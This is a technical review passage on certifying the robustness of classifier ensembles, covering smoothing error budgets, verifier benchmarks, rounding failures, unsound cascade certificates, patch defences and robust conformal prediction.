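For example, let σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25. Suppose that on noisy copies of a photograph the classifier returns "cat" with probability at least 60%, "dog" at most 36% and "fox" at most 7%. Within the neighbourhood, "cat" could fall to 40%, "dog" could rise to 56% and "fox" to 16%. "Fox" cannot overtake "cat", so the member's computed set is {cat, dog}.

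This method only runs the classifier, without analysing its internal structure, so it applies to large networks such as the certified ImageNet classifier in the work of Zargarbashi and colleagues. The analyst cannot calculate the probabilities exactly and has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies, so the estimated limits may be wrong. Analysts usually fix a small total chance of error in advance, such as 0.1%, for all the limits used for one input.

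With several smoothed members, the allowances add up. If member i has an error allowance of α_i, the chance that at least one set lacks a label it should contain is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_n.

The chance that at least one member's certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the members' separate chances of error, even if their errors are related. Ten members with an error allowance of 0.1% each therefore give a joint certificate with an allowance of 1%. The analyst can lower the total to 0.1% by allowing each member 0.01%, which takes only about a third more noisy copies per member under a common sampling bound. Members with deterministic proofs add nothing to the sum.

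The allowance applies to each input separately. With a 1% allowance, an average of up to 100 out of 10,000 images could have a faulty set, though not all of these would lead to false certificates. The system also has to estimate the smoothed label of each input it receives, and that estimate needs its own allowance.

The neighbourhoods must also match. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An analyst combining a smoothed member with members analysed by intervals over the 8/255 neighbourhood therefore needs a smoothing guarantee with a radius of at least that length.

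### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Kaulen and colleagues give detailed results for the 2025 verification competition, the edition before the one Ladner and colleagues report. They observe that the best tools are converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems. Each problem concerns one network and one set of inputs, and usually the question is whether an image classifier is robust at a particular image.

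| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
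| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters poorly predicts how hard its problems are to solve. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems only one pixel can change. The vision transformers are tiny and their problems allow changes of at most 1/255, yet the tool left more than a third of those problems unsolved. Transformers are harder to bound because they multiply internal quantities and use functions with more complicated curves than the ReLU. The organisers reduced the number of layers to make the transformer problems manageable, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of clean images correctly.

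These shares aren't estimates of certified accuracy. For the transformers and the residual networks, the people who set the problems removed images that a basic linear method could verify, so the remaining ones are harder than usual. But the CIFAR-100 networks had training that can make a network easier to verify. A network of the same size trained only for accuracy could be much harder to verify.

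The time limit also matters more for an ensemble. The tools had 100 seconds for each transformer or residual-network problem. At that rate, checking nine rival labels separately for each of ten members could take two and a half hours for one image. It should usually take far less time, since quickly computed bounds remove many labels and the analyst can stop checking a rival once one member rules it out. Still, complete verification of large ensembles is more practical for checking a fixed test set than for answering users immediately.

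### When a proof fails on a real computer

All these methods except smoothing can give guarantees that don't depend on chance, but most of the proofs ignore the rounding that computers do. With rounding, even the order of additions can change a result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. The result is 0 if a computer works from left to right in a common 64-bit format, rounding downwards, but 1 if it subtracts first and then adds 1. Graphics processors and software libraries use different orders, sometimes unpredictably.

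Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers by altering an MNIST network so that its behaviour depended on how the computer carried out the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one level of precision and 0.11% at another. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks. Because the networks were deliberately sabotaged, these results are little evidence of how often an honestly trained network will violate its certificate. The problem matters most when the analyst receives a network from somebody he doesn't trust.

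Murray found failures in networks that nobody had sabotaged. He examined a certifier whose code came with a formal proof of correctness, and found pairs of nearby inputs that a network classified differently although the certifier declared one of them robust. Such pairs existed for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the distances between them were far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit formats, which people often use to save time and memory, some were large enough to matter. Murray proposes requiring a somewhat larger margin that covers the worst possible rounding error, and he reports that certification remains practical with this stricter test.

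Rounding can also cause errors in the certifier's own calculations. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with two extremely small weights. That would mean the scores never change, so the certifier would accept any input with a positive margin, however close it was to the boundary between the labels.

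Other wrong proofs come from mistakes in the tools. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, set by the team behind α,β-CROWN. That team's tool found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA 18. Small numerical differences also affected the scoring. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another. When the organisers required an exact violation, the tool NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 problems with 190 reported proofs. With a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

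Wrongly excluding even one label can make an ensemble's certificate false. To guard against this, an analyst might require at least two classifiers, analysed with different tools, to rule out each rival label. The certificate would then still hold if either analysis were wrong, but the system would certify fewer answers.

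## What exactly does a certified answer guarantee?

Even if every computed set is correct, a certificate holds only for a particular output rule, which is how the system turns its members' labels into an answer. So far that rule has been unanimity. If a system using this rule certifies y for an input x, it returns either y or nothing for every input in B(x). Other rules can produce false certificates with the same members and sets, and researchers have used one such rule in published experiments.

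### An attacker can still force an abstention

The certificate doesn't stop an attacker from making the members disagree, as the certified photograph of a cat showed, and the system then returns no label. This hardly matters if the system sorts holiday photographs, but a car that can't classify a stop sign needs a safe way to proceed without the label.

A guarantee against abstention requires every member's set to be {y}. Every member then returns y throughout B(x), so the system always answers there. If one member can return another label at some x′, then at x′ the members either disagree or all return that other label, so the system doesn't return y. Intersecting the sets doesn't help here, because a rival label must be missing from every set, whereas the ordinary certificate needs it to be missing from only one. Adding members that agree on x can therefore make this stronger guarantee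 harder to get but never easier, the reverse of its effect on the ordinary certificate.

For the ten MNIST networks of Jonas and Evans, the ordinary guarantee covered 85.4% of test images. The stronger guarantee requires all ten networks to be robust at the same image. It could cover at most 8.5% of the images, because the network specializing in threes could be certified on no more than that.

In their two-classifier defence against patches, Zhou and colleagues call the stronger guarantee "unwavering certification". It means that no patch can change the label or trigger a warning. Their example is a passport gate that should still match a traveller whose face is partly injured or covered, without calling an officer. Their system issues this certificate when both classifiers return the same label and each is robust by itself. With the best settings, it did so correctly for 78.75% of test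 images on CIFAR-10, 52.50% on CIFAR-100 and 44.68% on ImageNet. These shares are much higher than 8.5% because both classifiers are general-purpose defences, while each MNIST network specialised in one digit.

If the operator abstains on undecided cases, an attacker can also try to force an abstention. The certificate at x limits the labels that the members can agree on at x′, but it doesn't ensure that the system can certify its answer at x′. The attacker may be able to move the input to an x′ where all members still return y but the intersection for the new neighbourhood contains a second label, so the system abstains.

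### Why the members must agree on the input

When the sets share a single label but the members disagree on the input, returning that label would turn some abstentions into answers. But two inputs within each other's neighbourhoods can then receive different labels, both supposedly certified.

Suppose inputs are points on a line and a permitted change moves a point by at most 1. Two members label the line as follows.

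| Part of the line | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| up to −0.5 | y | y |
| between −0.5 and 1.5 | a | b |
| from 1.5 | z | z |

The neighbourhood of 0 runs from −1 to 1. Member 1 can return y or a there, and member 2 can return y or b, so the only shared label is y. The neighbourhood of 1 runs from 0 to 2. Member 1 can return a or z there, and member 2 can return b or z, so the only shared label is z. A system that returns the shared label therefore returns y at 0 and z at 1, although each point is a permitted alteration of the other.

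The sets in this example are exact, so better analysis wouldn't help. The rule returns y everywhere below 0.5 and z everywhere above it, so the inputs 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels, each with a certificate that supposedly covers changes of up to 1. Computing the sets over a larger radius R doesn't fix the rule. If the middle section is 2R long, the answer still switches from y to z at its midpoint.

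The shared-label rule fails because it does not require the members to agree before it answers. At input 1, it uses labels that the members give as far away as 2, which is outside the neighbourhood of 0, so the analysis at 0 does not limit its answer.

Requiring the members to agree on the input removes the fault, because the proof for the unanimity rule then applies. That proof uses the fact that any label all members give at an input in B(x) is in every set computed for x. On the line, a system with this requirement abstains at both 0 and 1. It answers y up to −0.5 and z from 1.5, and those regions are 2 apart, which is twice the permitted change.

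### Cascades

Cascades involve a similar mistake with ordinary certificates for single classifiers, because they return the certificate of whichever network answers as if it covered the whole cascade. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, introduced a cascade because training a network to be certifiable restricts it so much that many of its weights shrink to zero. They trained several networks in sequence, each only on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, they reported that the share of test images without a correct and certified answer fell from 46.1% for a single network to 36.4% for a cascade, while the error on unaltered images rose from 31.7% to 35.9%.

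Mangal and colleagues prove that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is true. Their proof needs only two members. In an example on the same kind of line, again with changes of up to 1, member 1 returns "dog" below 0.5 and "cat" at 0.5 and above, while member 2 returns "cat" everywhere.

At 0, member 1 is not robust, because its label changes at 0.5. Member 2 is robust, so the cascade returns "cat" and certifies it. At −0.8, member 1 is robust, because it returns "dog" from −1.8 to 0.2, so the cascade stops at member 1 and returns "dog". The two inputs are 0.8 apart, so the certificate at 0 was false. Both members' guarantees held, but neither covers which member answers, and the attacker changed that.

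The unanimity rule would have abstained at 0, because member 1 returns "dog" there and member 2 returns "cat". The cascade issues the certificate without checking for this disagreement.

### How the attack on cascades works

To find out how often this happens in practice, Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack program and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released, which each contained two to seven networks. The program starts from the cascade's label y for an image x and looks for a member network that could take over and give a different label.

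A member that returns y at x can't have a valid certificate for another label at x′, because x lies within the neighbourhood of x′ and the member would have to return that other label at x too. The program therefore targets the members that return something other than y at x. For each one, it searches for an altered image at which its certificate succeeds and those of all earlier members fail. The program also always targets the last member, because the cascade returns that member's label when no certificate succeeds.

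Running the certifier at every step of the search would take too long, so the program uses scores instead. It raises the target's score for the desired label and pushes the earlier members' scores closer together, since certificates tend to fail where the top scores are close. On one MNIST cascade, this cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 to 0.06 minutes. The faster attack was slightly weaker, leaving 7.67% of the test images correctly classified, compared with 4.93% for the slower one.

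The table gives five of the fifteen results. The third column is a share of the images in the second column, and the others are shares of the whole test set.

| Images and permitted change | Cascade: claimed correct and certified | Attack succeeded | Cascade: still correct under attack | Best single network: correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by 0.1 | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
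| MNIST, each pixel by 0.3 | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% | 56.21% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.58 | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% | 43.96% |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 2/255 | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 36/255 | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% | 50.26% |

In the top two MNIST rows, the cascade was right under attack far less often than the best single network was both certified and right. A likely reason is that the later networks were trained only on examples that earlier ones had failed to certify, so they may be confidently wrong about easy digits. When the networks from the top row voted with equal weight, they classified only 61.68% of unaltered images correctly.

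The paper's introduction overstates how badly the cascades do under attack, especially on CIFAR-10. It states that their accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of the best single network, but the full results show this for only seven of the fifteen cascades, all on MNIST. The other eight, including every CIFAR-10 cascade, scored higher. They may be more robust than the single network, but this isn't proven, because a stronger attack might find more adversarial examples.

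The attack also didn't cover the cascade behind the 36.4% figure, because the released files contained only one of its networks. The proof still applies, so the method that produced the figure can't certify the cascade, however robust it really is.

### Combinations that preserve soundness

Mangal and colleagues call a way of combining classifiers soundness-preserving if the combined certificate is sound whenever all the members' certificates are. Cascading fails this test. They propose weighted voting instead, where the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. It certifies that label, y, if for every other label j

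certified votes for y > all uncertified votes + certified votes for j.

A certified vote comes from a member whose own certificate succeeded at x, so that member votes the same way throughout B(x). Only uncertified votes can change, and in the worst case they all go to the same rival. Suppose five members have one vote each. Three give certified votes for "cat", one gives an uncertified vote for "cat" and one gives a certified vote for "dog". "Cat" keeps at least three votes and "dog" can get at most two, so "cat" is certified.

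Voting could in principle certify many more images than any single member does. Mangal and colleagues imagine 100 images and three members, each correct and certified on 50 images. If exactly two members are correct and certified on each of 75 images, the vote is certified on all 75.

The images on which real networks were certified didn't overlap in a way that made voting useful. With the networks from the top row of the table, an equal vote was correct and certified on 0.01% of images, because almost no image had enough networks certified on it. A program that chose the weights gave the first network 99.6% of the vote, so the others had no effect. Mangal and colleagues then used the full training set to train three networks that differed only in their random starting points and random training order. These networks were certifiable on nearly the same images, so an equal vote did no better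 than the best network. It scored 95.56% on MNIST, against 95.61% for the best network, and 43.48% on CIFAR-10, against 46.43%.

Under this definition, a sound ensemble must keep its label throughout B(x) and cannot abstain. The unanimity rule meets this definition only when every member's set of possible labels is {y}. The intersection preserves only the weaker guarantee that the system returns y or abstains.

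The intersection also uses more information than these voting ensembles, which use only each member's label and whether its certificate succeeded. An analyst with only that information must treat a failed certificate as a set containing every label. The intersection then reduces to the simple test of Jonas and Evans, which requires one member to be robust by itself.

Certificates are easier to combine when they all concern the same classifier. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to one smoothed classifier and uses the largest radius. This is valid because every method certifies the same classifier, so the largest radius holds even if other methods give smaller ones. It also takes almost no extra computation, since all the methods use the same noisy samples. In a cascade, each certificate concerns a different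 classifier, so a certificate for one member doesn't automatically hold for the whole cascade.

### Can a cascade be certified properly?

A sound certificate for a system that chooses between classifiers has to cover the choice as well as the chosen classifier. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) use a separate selector that sends each image either to a smoothed network that can be certified or to a more accurate ordinary network that can't. If the selector provably keeps choosing the smoothed network for changes up to one radius, and that network provably keeps its label up to another radius, the system reports the smaller radius. If the selector provably chooses the ordinary network, the system returns that network's label without a certificate. If neither choice is provable, the system returns a label only when both networks agree on it.

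On ImageNet, the ordinary network alone classified 83.4% of unaltered images correctly but had no certificates. The smoothed network alone classified 57.2% correctly, and gave a correct label certified at radius 1.0 for 42.2% of all images. With one setting, the combined system reached 80.0% and 28.2% on the same two measures. Its certified share is lower than the smoothed network's because the selector sent many images to the ordinary network, but the fault in the cascades doesn't affect this figure. Like other smoothing certificates, the combined system's certificates hold with high probability, and the system splits its error allowance between the selector and the smoothed network.

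Another solution is to limit how often the cascade fails instead of certifying individual inputs. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) does this for a cascade that Mangal and colleagues also list as unsound. Its main theorem limits the share of inputs, drawn from the same source as the training data, for which some permitted change prevents a correct answer. A member of this cascade answers only if it gives the same label to every original that the received input could have come from, so its answer always matches its own label for the true original. The answer can therefore be wrong only if that member mislabels the unaltered input, and the training procedure keeps such errors rare.

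Suppose each new member is robust on at least a share β of the inputs that its predecessors can't handle, and wrong on at most a share e of them. With T members, the failure rate is at most

e/β + (1 − β)^T.

The last term covers inputs on which no member is robust. For example, if β is 10% and e is 0.25%, then 37 members keep the failure rate below 5%. The theorem assumes that permitted changes never alter the true label. "Robust" here means robust over twice the permitted distance, because an attacker can move the input by the full distance and the member's check then extends the same distance from the moved input. Blum and colleagues prove that robustness over the ordinary distance isn't enough in general when β is at most one half.

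This cascade can also support certificates for individual inputs, although neither paper includes the following derivation. Suppose all its members return y for an unaltered input x. Any member that answers for an altered version of x must give it the same label it gives x, which is y. So if the cascade abstains whenever no member can answer, it either returns y or abstains throughout B(x). The unanimity rule gives the same guarantee, which also depends on the members agreeing at x. The cascade of Wong and colleagues doesn't check for that agreement, and it returns the last member's label when every certificate fails.

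Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Mangal and colleagues (ICLR 2023) or a repaired version of the cascade they attacked. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) presents the cascade of Blum and colleagues again, still with a limit on the overall failure rate.

More recent work also limits average losses in cascades of language models, which pass a query from one model to the next until they accept an answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) first fixes the whole cascade, including the thresholds for accepting an answer, and then runs it on a separate set of test queries for each stage. It adds one imaginary query with the worst possible loss to each set. If a stage contributes a total loss of 2 over 99 queries, the corrected average is (2 + 1)/100, or 3%. The operator deploys the cascade only if every stage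 stays within its limit, and otherwise uses a fallback chosen in advance. Because the test runs the whole cascade, it includes the effect of switching between models. But the method limits only the average loss, so the answer to a particular query may still change when someone rewords it slightly.

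## Can the intersection recover the right label from an input that has already been altered?

The guarantees so far limit what further changes to the received input could do. Often, though, the system receives an input z that an attacker may already have altered, and the user wants the label of the clean input x that z came from. The certificate for unanimous answers helps a little, because over a suitable neighbourhood it shows that the members can't have agreed on any other label at x. It doesn't show that they agreed at x, or that the label is true. Recovering the true label from z requires an assumption about how well the members classify clean inputs.

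### Working back to the clean input

Suppose every classifier labels the original input x correctly, and call that label t. For each classifier, the analyst computes the set of labels it can return over all the inputs that could have been altered to produce z. One of those inputs is x, so every set contains t. If the sets share only one label, it must be t. If they share two or three, t is among them, which may still help a person who takes over the case.

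The members don't have to agree on z. In the last row of the earlier table of animal photographs, the unanimity rule abstained because one member disagreed, although "cat" was the only label in all three sets. If the operator can assume that all three members label the unaltered photograph correctly, the system can return "cat".

The intersection can recover the right label even when every member misclassifies z. Suppose one member returns "dog" and has the set {cat, dog}, while another returns "fox" and has the set {cat, fox}. If both were right about the clean photograph, it shows a cat, because "cat" is the only label both could have given it.

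In the earlier example on a line, answering without agreement led to contradictory certificates at two inputs. But the members disagreed at both inputs, so at least one member was wrong about each.

### Which inputs could z have come from?

The sets must cover the inverse neighbourhood of z, which contains every input that a permitted change could turn into z:

B⁻¹(z) = { x : z in B(x) }.

The set of images that could have been altered to produce z is often the same as B(z), the set of images that altering z could produce. If changing each pixel of x by at most 8/255 gives z, then changing each pixel of z by at most 8/255 can give x back. The same is true of patches, because repainting the same square can restore the original image.

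An attacker's limits may allow a change but not its reversal. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, consider inputs made of zeros and ones, with separate limits on how many of each the attacker may flip. Suppose he may turn up to three zeros into ones, but only one 1 into a zero. Getting from the altered input z back to the original x may then require turning three ones into zeros, so the inverse neighbourhood swaps the two limits. An analyst who used B(z) instead could miss x, and the computed sets could lack the true label.

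Zargarbashi and colleagues give a similar example for text, where insertions and deletions are each other's inverse. The inverse neighbourhood can then be much larger than the neighbourhood. An attacker who may delete one word from a ten-word sentence can produce at most ten nine-word sentences. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 500,000 ten-word sentences could have become a given nine-word sentence through one deletion.

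### What if some members are wrong?

The assumption that every member is right about x is a strong one. If five members are each wrong on 5% of clean inputs, the assumption could fail on up to 25% of them.

If the analysis is sound, an empty intersection means that the assumption has failed. Either a member was wrong about x or the attacker made a larger change than the neighbourhood allows, but the empty intersection doesn't show which. The assumption can also fail when the intersection isn't empty. Suppose the clean photograph shows a cat, but one member wrongly labels it "dog" and has the set {dog}. If the other member's set is {cat, dog}, the only shared label is "dog", and the system would return it as if it were proven correct.

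A weaker assumption is that at most k of the n members are wrong about x. At least n − k members then return t for x, so t is in at least n − k of the sets. The analyst keeps only the labels that appear in at least n − k sets. This rule gives the intersection when k = 0 and the union when k = n − 1.

For example, suppose five members have the sets {cat, dog}, {cat, fox}, {cat}, {dog, wolf} and {cat, fox, wolf}. No label is in all five, so at least one member was wrong about the clean photograph, assuming the change was within the limit. With k = 1, the analyst keeps labels that are in at least four sets. "Cat" is in four and every other label is in two, so the photograph shows a cat. The fourth member must have been wrong, because it can't return "cat" for any input that z could have come from.

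The answer is the same with k = 2, since "cat" is still the only label in at least three sets. With k = 3, all four labels remain. In general, if no rival label is in more than m sets, the answer is safe as long as at most n − m − 1 members are wrong. Here m is 2, so the answer is safe with up to two wrong members.

This tolerance leaves more cases undecided, because k + 1 members have to rule out a rival label, whereas one is enough when k = 0. It also protects against faulty analysis. The true label survives if at most k sets lack it, whether because the member was wrong or because the tool that computed the set made a mistake.

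Allowing one wrong member helps most when the members err on different inputs. If five members are each wrong on 5% of clean inputs and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong on 22.6% of inputs, but two or more are wrong on only 2.3%. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same inputs, so the real figure is probably higher than 2.3%.

### When only one classifier is sure to be right

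Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, assume much less about the individual classifiers. They start with a family of classifiers, usually infinite, and assume that one of them labels every input correctly. They discard every classifier that mislabels a training example. The perfect classifier is among those left, but nobody knows which one it is.

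This is like the case k = n − 1. The true label must be in the perfect classifier's set, but the analyst doesn't know which set that is and so has to use the union. The system can answer only if the union contains a single label, which means that all the remaining classifiers return that label throughout B⁻¹(z).

Suppose each classifier in a family labels points on a line "cat" below some threshold and "dog" above it. If the highest cat in the training data is at 2 and the lowest dog is at 5, any threshold between 2 and 5 fits the data, and all the classifiers that fit return "dog" from 5 upwards. If the system receives z = 9, it can return "dog" and guarantee that this is the label of the clean input, provided the attacker moved it by less than 4. At z = 5.5, the guarantee covers changes of less than 0.5. At z = 3, the classifiers that fit the data disagree, so the system abstains.

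Balcan and colleagues call each of these distances, 4 and 0.5, a reliability radius. A system with such guarantees is a robustly reliable learner. They prove that no learner can safely report a larger radius under the same assumptions. In the example, some of the remaining classifiers return "cat" at 4.9, and the training data doesn't rule them out.

The reliability radius guarantees the true label of the clean input if the family contains a perfect classifier, whereas an ordinary certificate can hold for a wrong label. Balcan and colleagues also give a version for data that no classifier in the family fits exactly. This version requires agreement among all classifiers whose training error is below a chosen limit, so it abstains more often.

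The attacker's motives can make the guarantee easier to get. Someone applying for a loan has no reason to falsify an application that deserves approval. If all the remaining classifiers refuse the submitted application, refusal is correct even if the applicant altered it, because only applicants who deserved refusal would alter theirs. The learner can therefore refuse it without checking the possible originals. Before approving an application, the learner still has to check every original it could have come from.

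For classifiers with a straight boundary through the origin, Balcan and colleagues show that useful radii can be common. They assume that the data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as the normal, scaled to have variance 1 in every direction. If the attacker can move an input by up to η₁ and the user wants a radius of at least η₂ afterwards, this works for at least

1 − 2(η₁ + η₂)

of clean inputs, minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With η₁ = 0.04 and η₂ = 0.06, for example, the share is 80% before subtracting that term.

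If a family of classifiers is flexible enough to fit almost any data, it will usually contain two that fit the training examples but disagree about z, and the learner then abstains. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) addresses this problem by also assuming that the true rule is fairly simple. It considers a different attack, in which the attacker adds false examples to the training data but does not alter the input.

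For each input, their learner returns a label and two levels of complexity. The lower level is the complexity of a classifier that fits the data and gives this label. The higher level is the complexity a classifier would need to fit the data and give a different label. If the true rule's complexity is below the higher level, the returned label is correct.

On a line, a classifier's complexity can be measured by how many times it switches between labels. Suppose the training data have cats at 1 and 2 and dogs at 5 and 6, and the new input is at 1.5. A classifier with one switch can fit the data and return "cat". A classifier that returns "dog" at 1.5 needs at least three switches to fit the data. "Cat" is therefore correct if the true rule has fewer than three switches.

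If the attacker may have added one example, the guarantee no longer holds. The "cat" label at 2 might be false, and a classifier that ignores it can return "dog" at 1.5 with only one switch. Equally simple classifiers can now give either label, so the learner abstains.

### Images that may already carry a patch

For patches, researchers have built and tested certificates that work on received images. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) label each pixel of a photograph as part of a road, a building and so on. Their system makes several copies of the photograph, hides most of each copy and uses another program to fill in the hidden parts. It then labels the pixels in every copy and takes a majority vote for each pixel. The copies show different vertical strips of the original, arranged so that a patch can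 affect at most two copies. If five copies all give a pixel the same label, at least three will still give it that label after any patch attack, so the majority can't change.

The operator can run this check on the received image z. If z differs from the clean image x only by a patch, then x also differs from z only by a patch, so x is in B(z). So if a pixel keeps its label throughout B(z), it has the same label in x. This proves only that the attacker didn't change the label, which could still be wrong because the classifier could be wrong about x. A defence that only guarantees a warning can't be used in this way, because the operator would also need to check for a warning on the clean image, which they don't have.

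An experimenter can't try every possible patch on every image to estimate how often certificates will survive an attack, so Yatsura and colleagues certify clean images against two patches at once. Any image one patch away from the altered image z is at most two patches away from the clean image x, so a pixel that passes this stricter test will also receive a certificate in every patched version. For changes of limited size, the equivalent test doubles the radius. Likewise, if the intersection contains only the true label over the doubled neighbourhood of x, it will contain only the true label for every z that the attacker can produce from x.

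On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, 41.96% of pixels were both correct and certified with two patches that each cover 0.1% of the image. The filling-in and voting make the system much less accurate. A standard measure of how well the labelled regions match the true ones fell from 53.08% for the original network to 19.73% for the version tested against two patches.

Defences that hide only a small part of the image keep more of their accuracy on unaltered images. One of these, PatchCURE, uses a set of masks chosen so that, for any patch, at least one mask hides it completely. It certifies an image if the label stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified image, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label the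 attacked image gets without a mask.

Their own system, MRCert, changes the test according to what it finds.

1. If every pair of masks leaves the image's label unchanged, MRCert returns that label. It adds a certificate if every set of three masks leaves it unchanged too.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which any two further masks make no difference to the label. This mask has probably hidden a patch. MRCert returns the label of the masked image, and adds a certificate if any three further masks make no difference either.
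3. If no single mask works, it tries pairs of masks and returns the best label it can find, without a certificate.

The certificates need extra masks because they have to cover all of B(z). If z already carries a patch, B(z) includes images with a second patch somewhere else.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of three datasets. The table covers only the altered images that the undefended network got wrong, and shows how many of these MRCert both labelled correctly and certified. ImageNette is an easier, ten-class version of ImageNet. All images were 224 by 224 pixels.

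| Dataset | Patch 16 pixels wide | Patch 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.8% |
| ImageNette | 88.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 46.6% |

PatchCURE scored zero in every case, as the proof implies. It was still better than MRCert at returning the right label without a certificate. With the smaller patch on ImageNet, it correctly labelled 67.6% of all the altered images, compared with 62.4% for MRCert. With the larger patch, the figures were 62.2% and 49.0%.

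These results come from one kind of attack. A stronger test on clean images checks whether every combination of four masks gives the same label. If so, every version of the image with one patch will receive that label and a certificate. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images passed with the correct label under MRCert for the smaller patch and 15.6% for the larger one. The voting classifier from CrossCert, adapted with the method of Yatsura and colleagues, reached 30.5% and 12.1%. It also classified fewer clean images correctly, 71.4% compared with 81.3% for MRCert. On CIFAR-10 with the larger patch, the voting classifier was very slightly ahead. MRCert took 34 hours to check the ImageNet validation set on one graphics processor, about 2.4 seconds for each of its 50,000 images.

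In an ensemble, a member with such a certificate for its label at z has only that label in its set. If two members have certificates for different labels, the intersection is empty, so either at least one of them was wrong about the clean image or the patch was larger than allowed.

### Sets that contain the true label 95% of the time

The sets so far list labels that a classifier might return, whereas conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces sets of labels that might be true. The user chooses a coverage level, such as 95%, and the set contains the true label with at least that probability. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but the sets will be larger.

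The method needs a separate collection of labelled examples, called the calibration set. For each example, it records a score for how well the true label fits according to the classifier, such as the probability the classifier gives that label. It then finds a threshold that about 95% of these scores reach. For a new input, it returns every label whose score reaches the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, so an attacker can break it by pushing the true label's score below the threshold.

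Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by considering the clean inputs that could have produced z. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski explain that one way is to compute an upper limit on each label's score over B⁻¹(z), and to keep the label if this limit reaches the threshold. Since x is in B⁻¹(z), the limit for the true label is at least its score at x. The new set therefore contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for x does.

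Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the received image scores 0.7 for "dog", 0.15 for "cat" and 0.05 for "fox". The ordinary set is {dog}. If an attacker could have changed each score by up to 0.1, the upper limits are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.15, so the robust set is {dog, cat}.

These limits usually come from randomized smoothing. Earlier methods needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each input to keep the sets reasonably small, while Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method needs about 150 on CIFAR-10.

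Intersecting the conformal sets of several classifiers can give a smaller one, but it misses the true label whenever any of the sets does. The chances of error can add up, as they do for smoothed members, so intersecting five 95% sets guarantees only 75% coverage. Even if the errors are independent, coverage is only 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. Guaranteeing 95% for the intersection would require 99% coverage from each of the five sets, which makes those sets larger.

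Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, study what happens when the analyst keeps labels that appear in some smaller share of the sets. This is the same relaxation as allowing k wrong members. The true label drops out only if at least k + 1 sets miss it. If each set misses it with probability at most α, the average number of sets that miss it is at most nα, so the chance of losing it is at most

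nα / (k + 1).

The table shows the guaranteed coverage for five 95% sets, however their errors are related.

| A label must be in | k | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| all five sets | 0 | 75% |
| at least four | 1 | 87.5% |
| at least three | 2 | 91.7% |
| at least two | 3 | 93.8% |
| at least one | 4 | 95% |

The same figures apply to possible-answer sets when each member classifies 95% of clean inputs correctly, because a sound set over B⁻¹(z) contains the true label whenever its member classifies x correctly.

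Gasparin and Ramdas recommend keeping the labels that are in more than half the sets. If each set has 95% coverage, this guarantees at least 90% coverage for any number of sets, a result that also appears in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The merged set never has more than twice as many labels as the average original set. In practice its coverage is often higher than 90%, especially if the sets' errors are nearly independent. To guarantee the full 95%, the analyst can instead draw a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and keep the labels whose share of the sets exceeds it.

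All these percentages are averages over every input, including those for which the merged set contains several labels. They can therefore be a misleading guide to the accuracy of a system that answers only when a single label is left. Suppose the intersection of five 95% sets contains a single label for 40% of inputs. Under the guarantee, the intersection can miss the true label on up to 25% of all inputs, and these could all be among the 40%. In the worst case, 62.5% of the system's answers would then be wrong.

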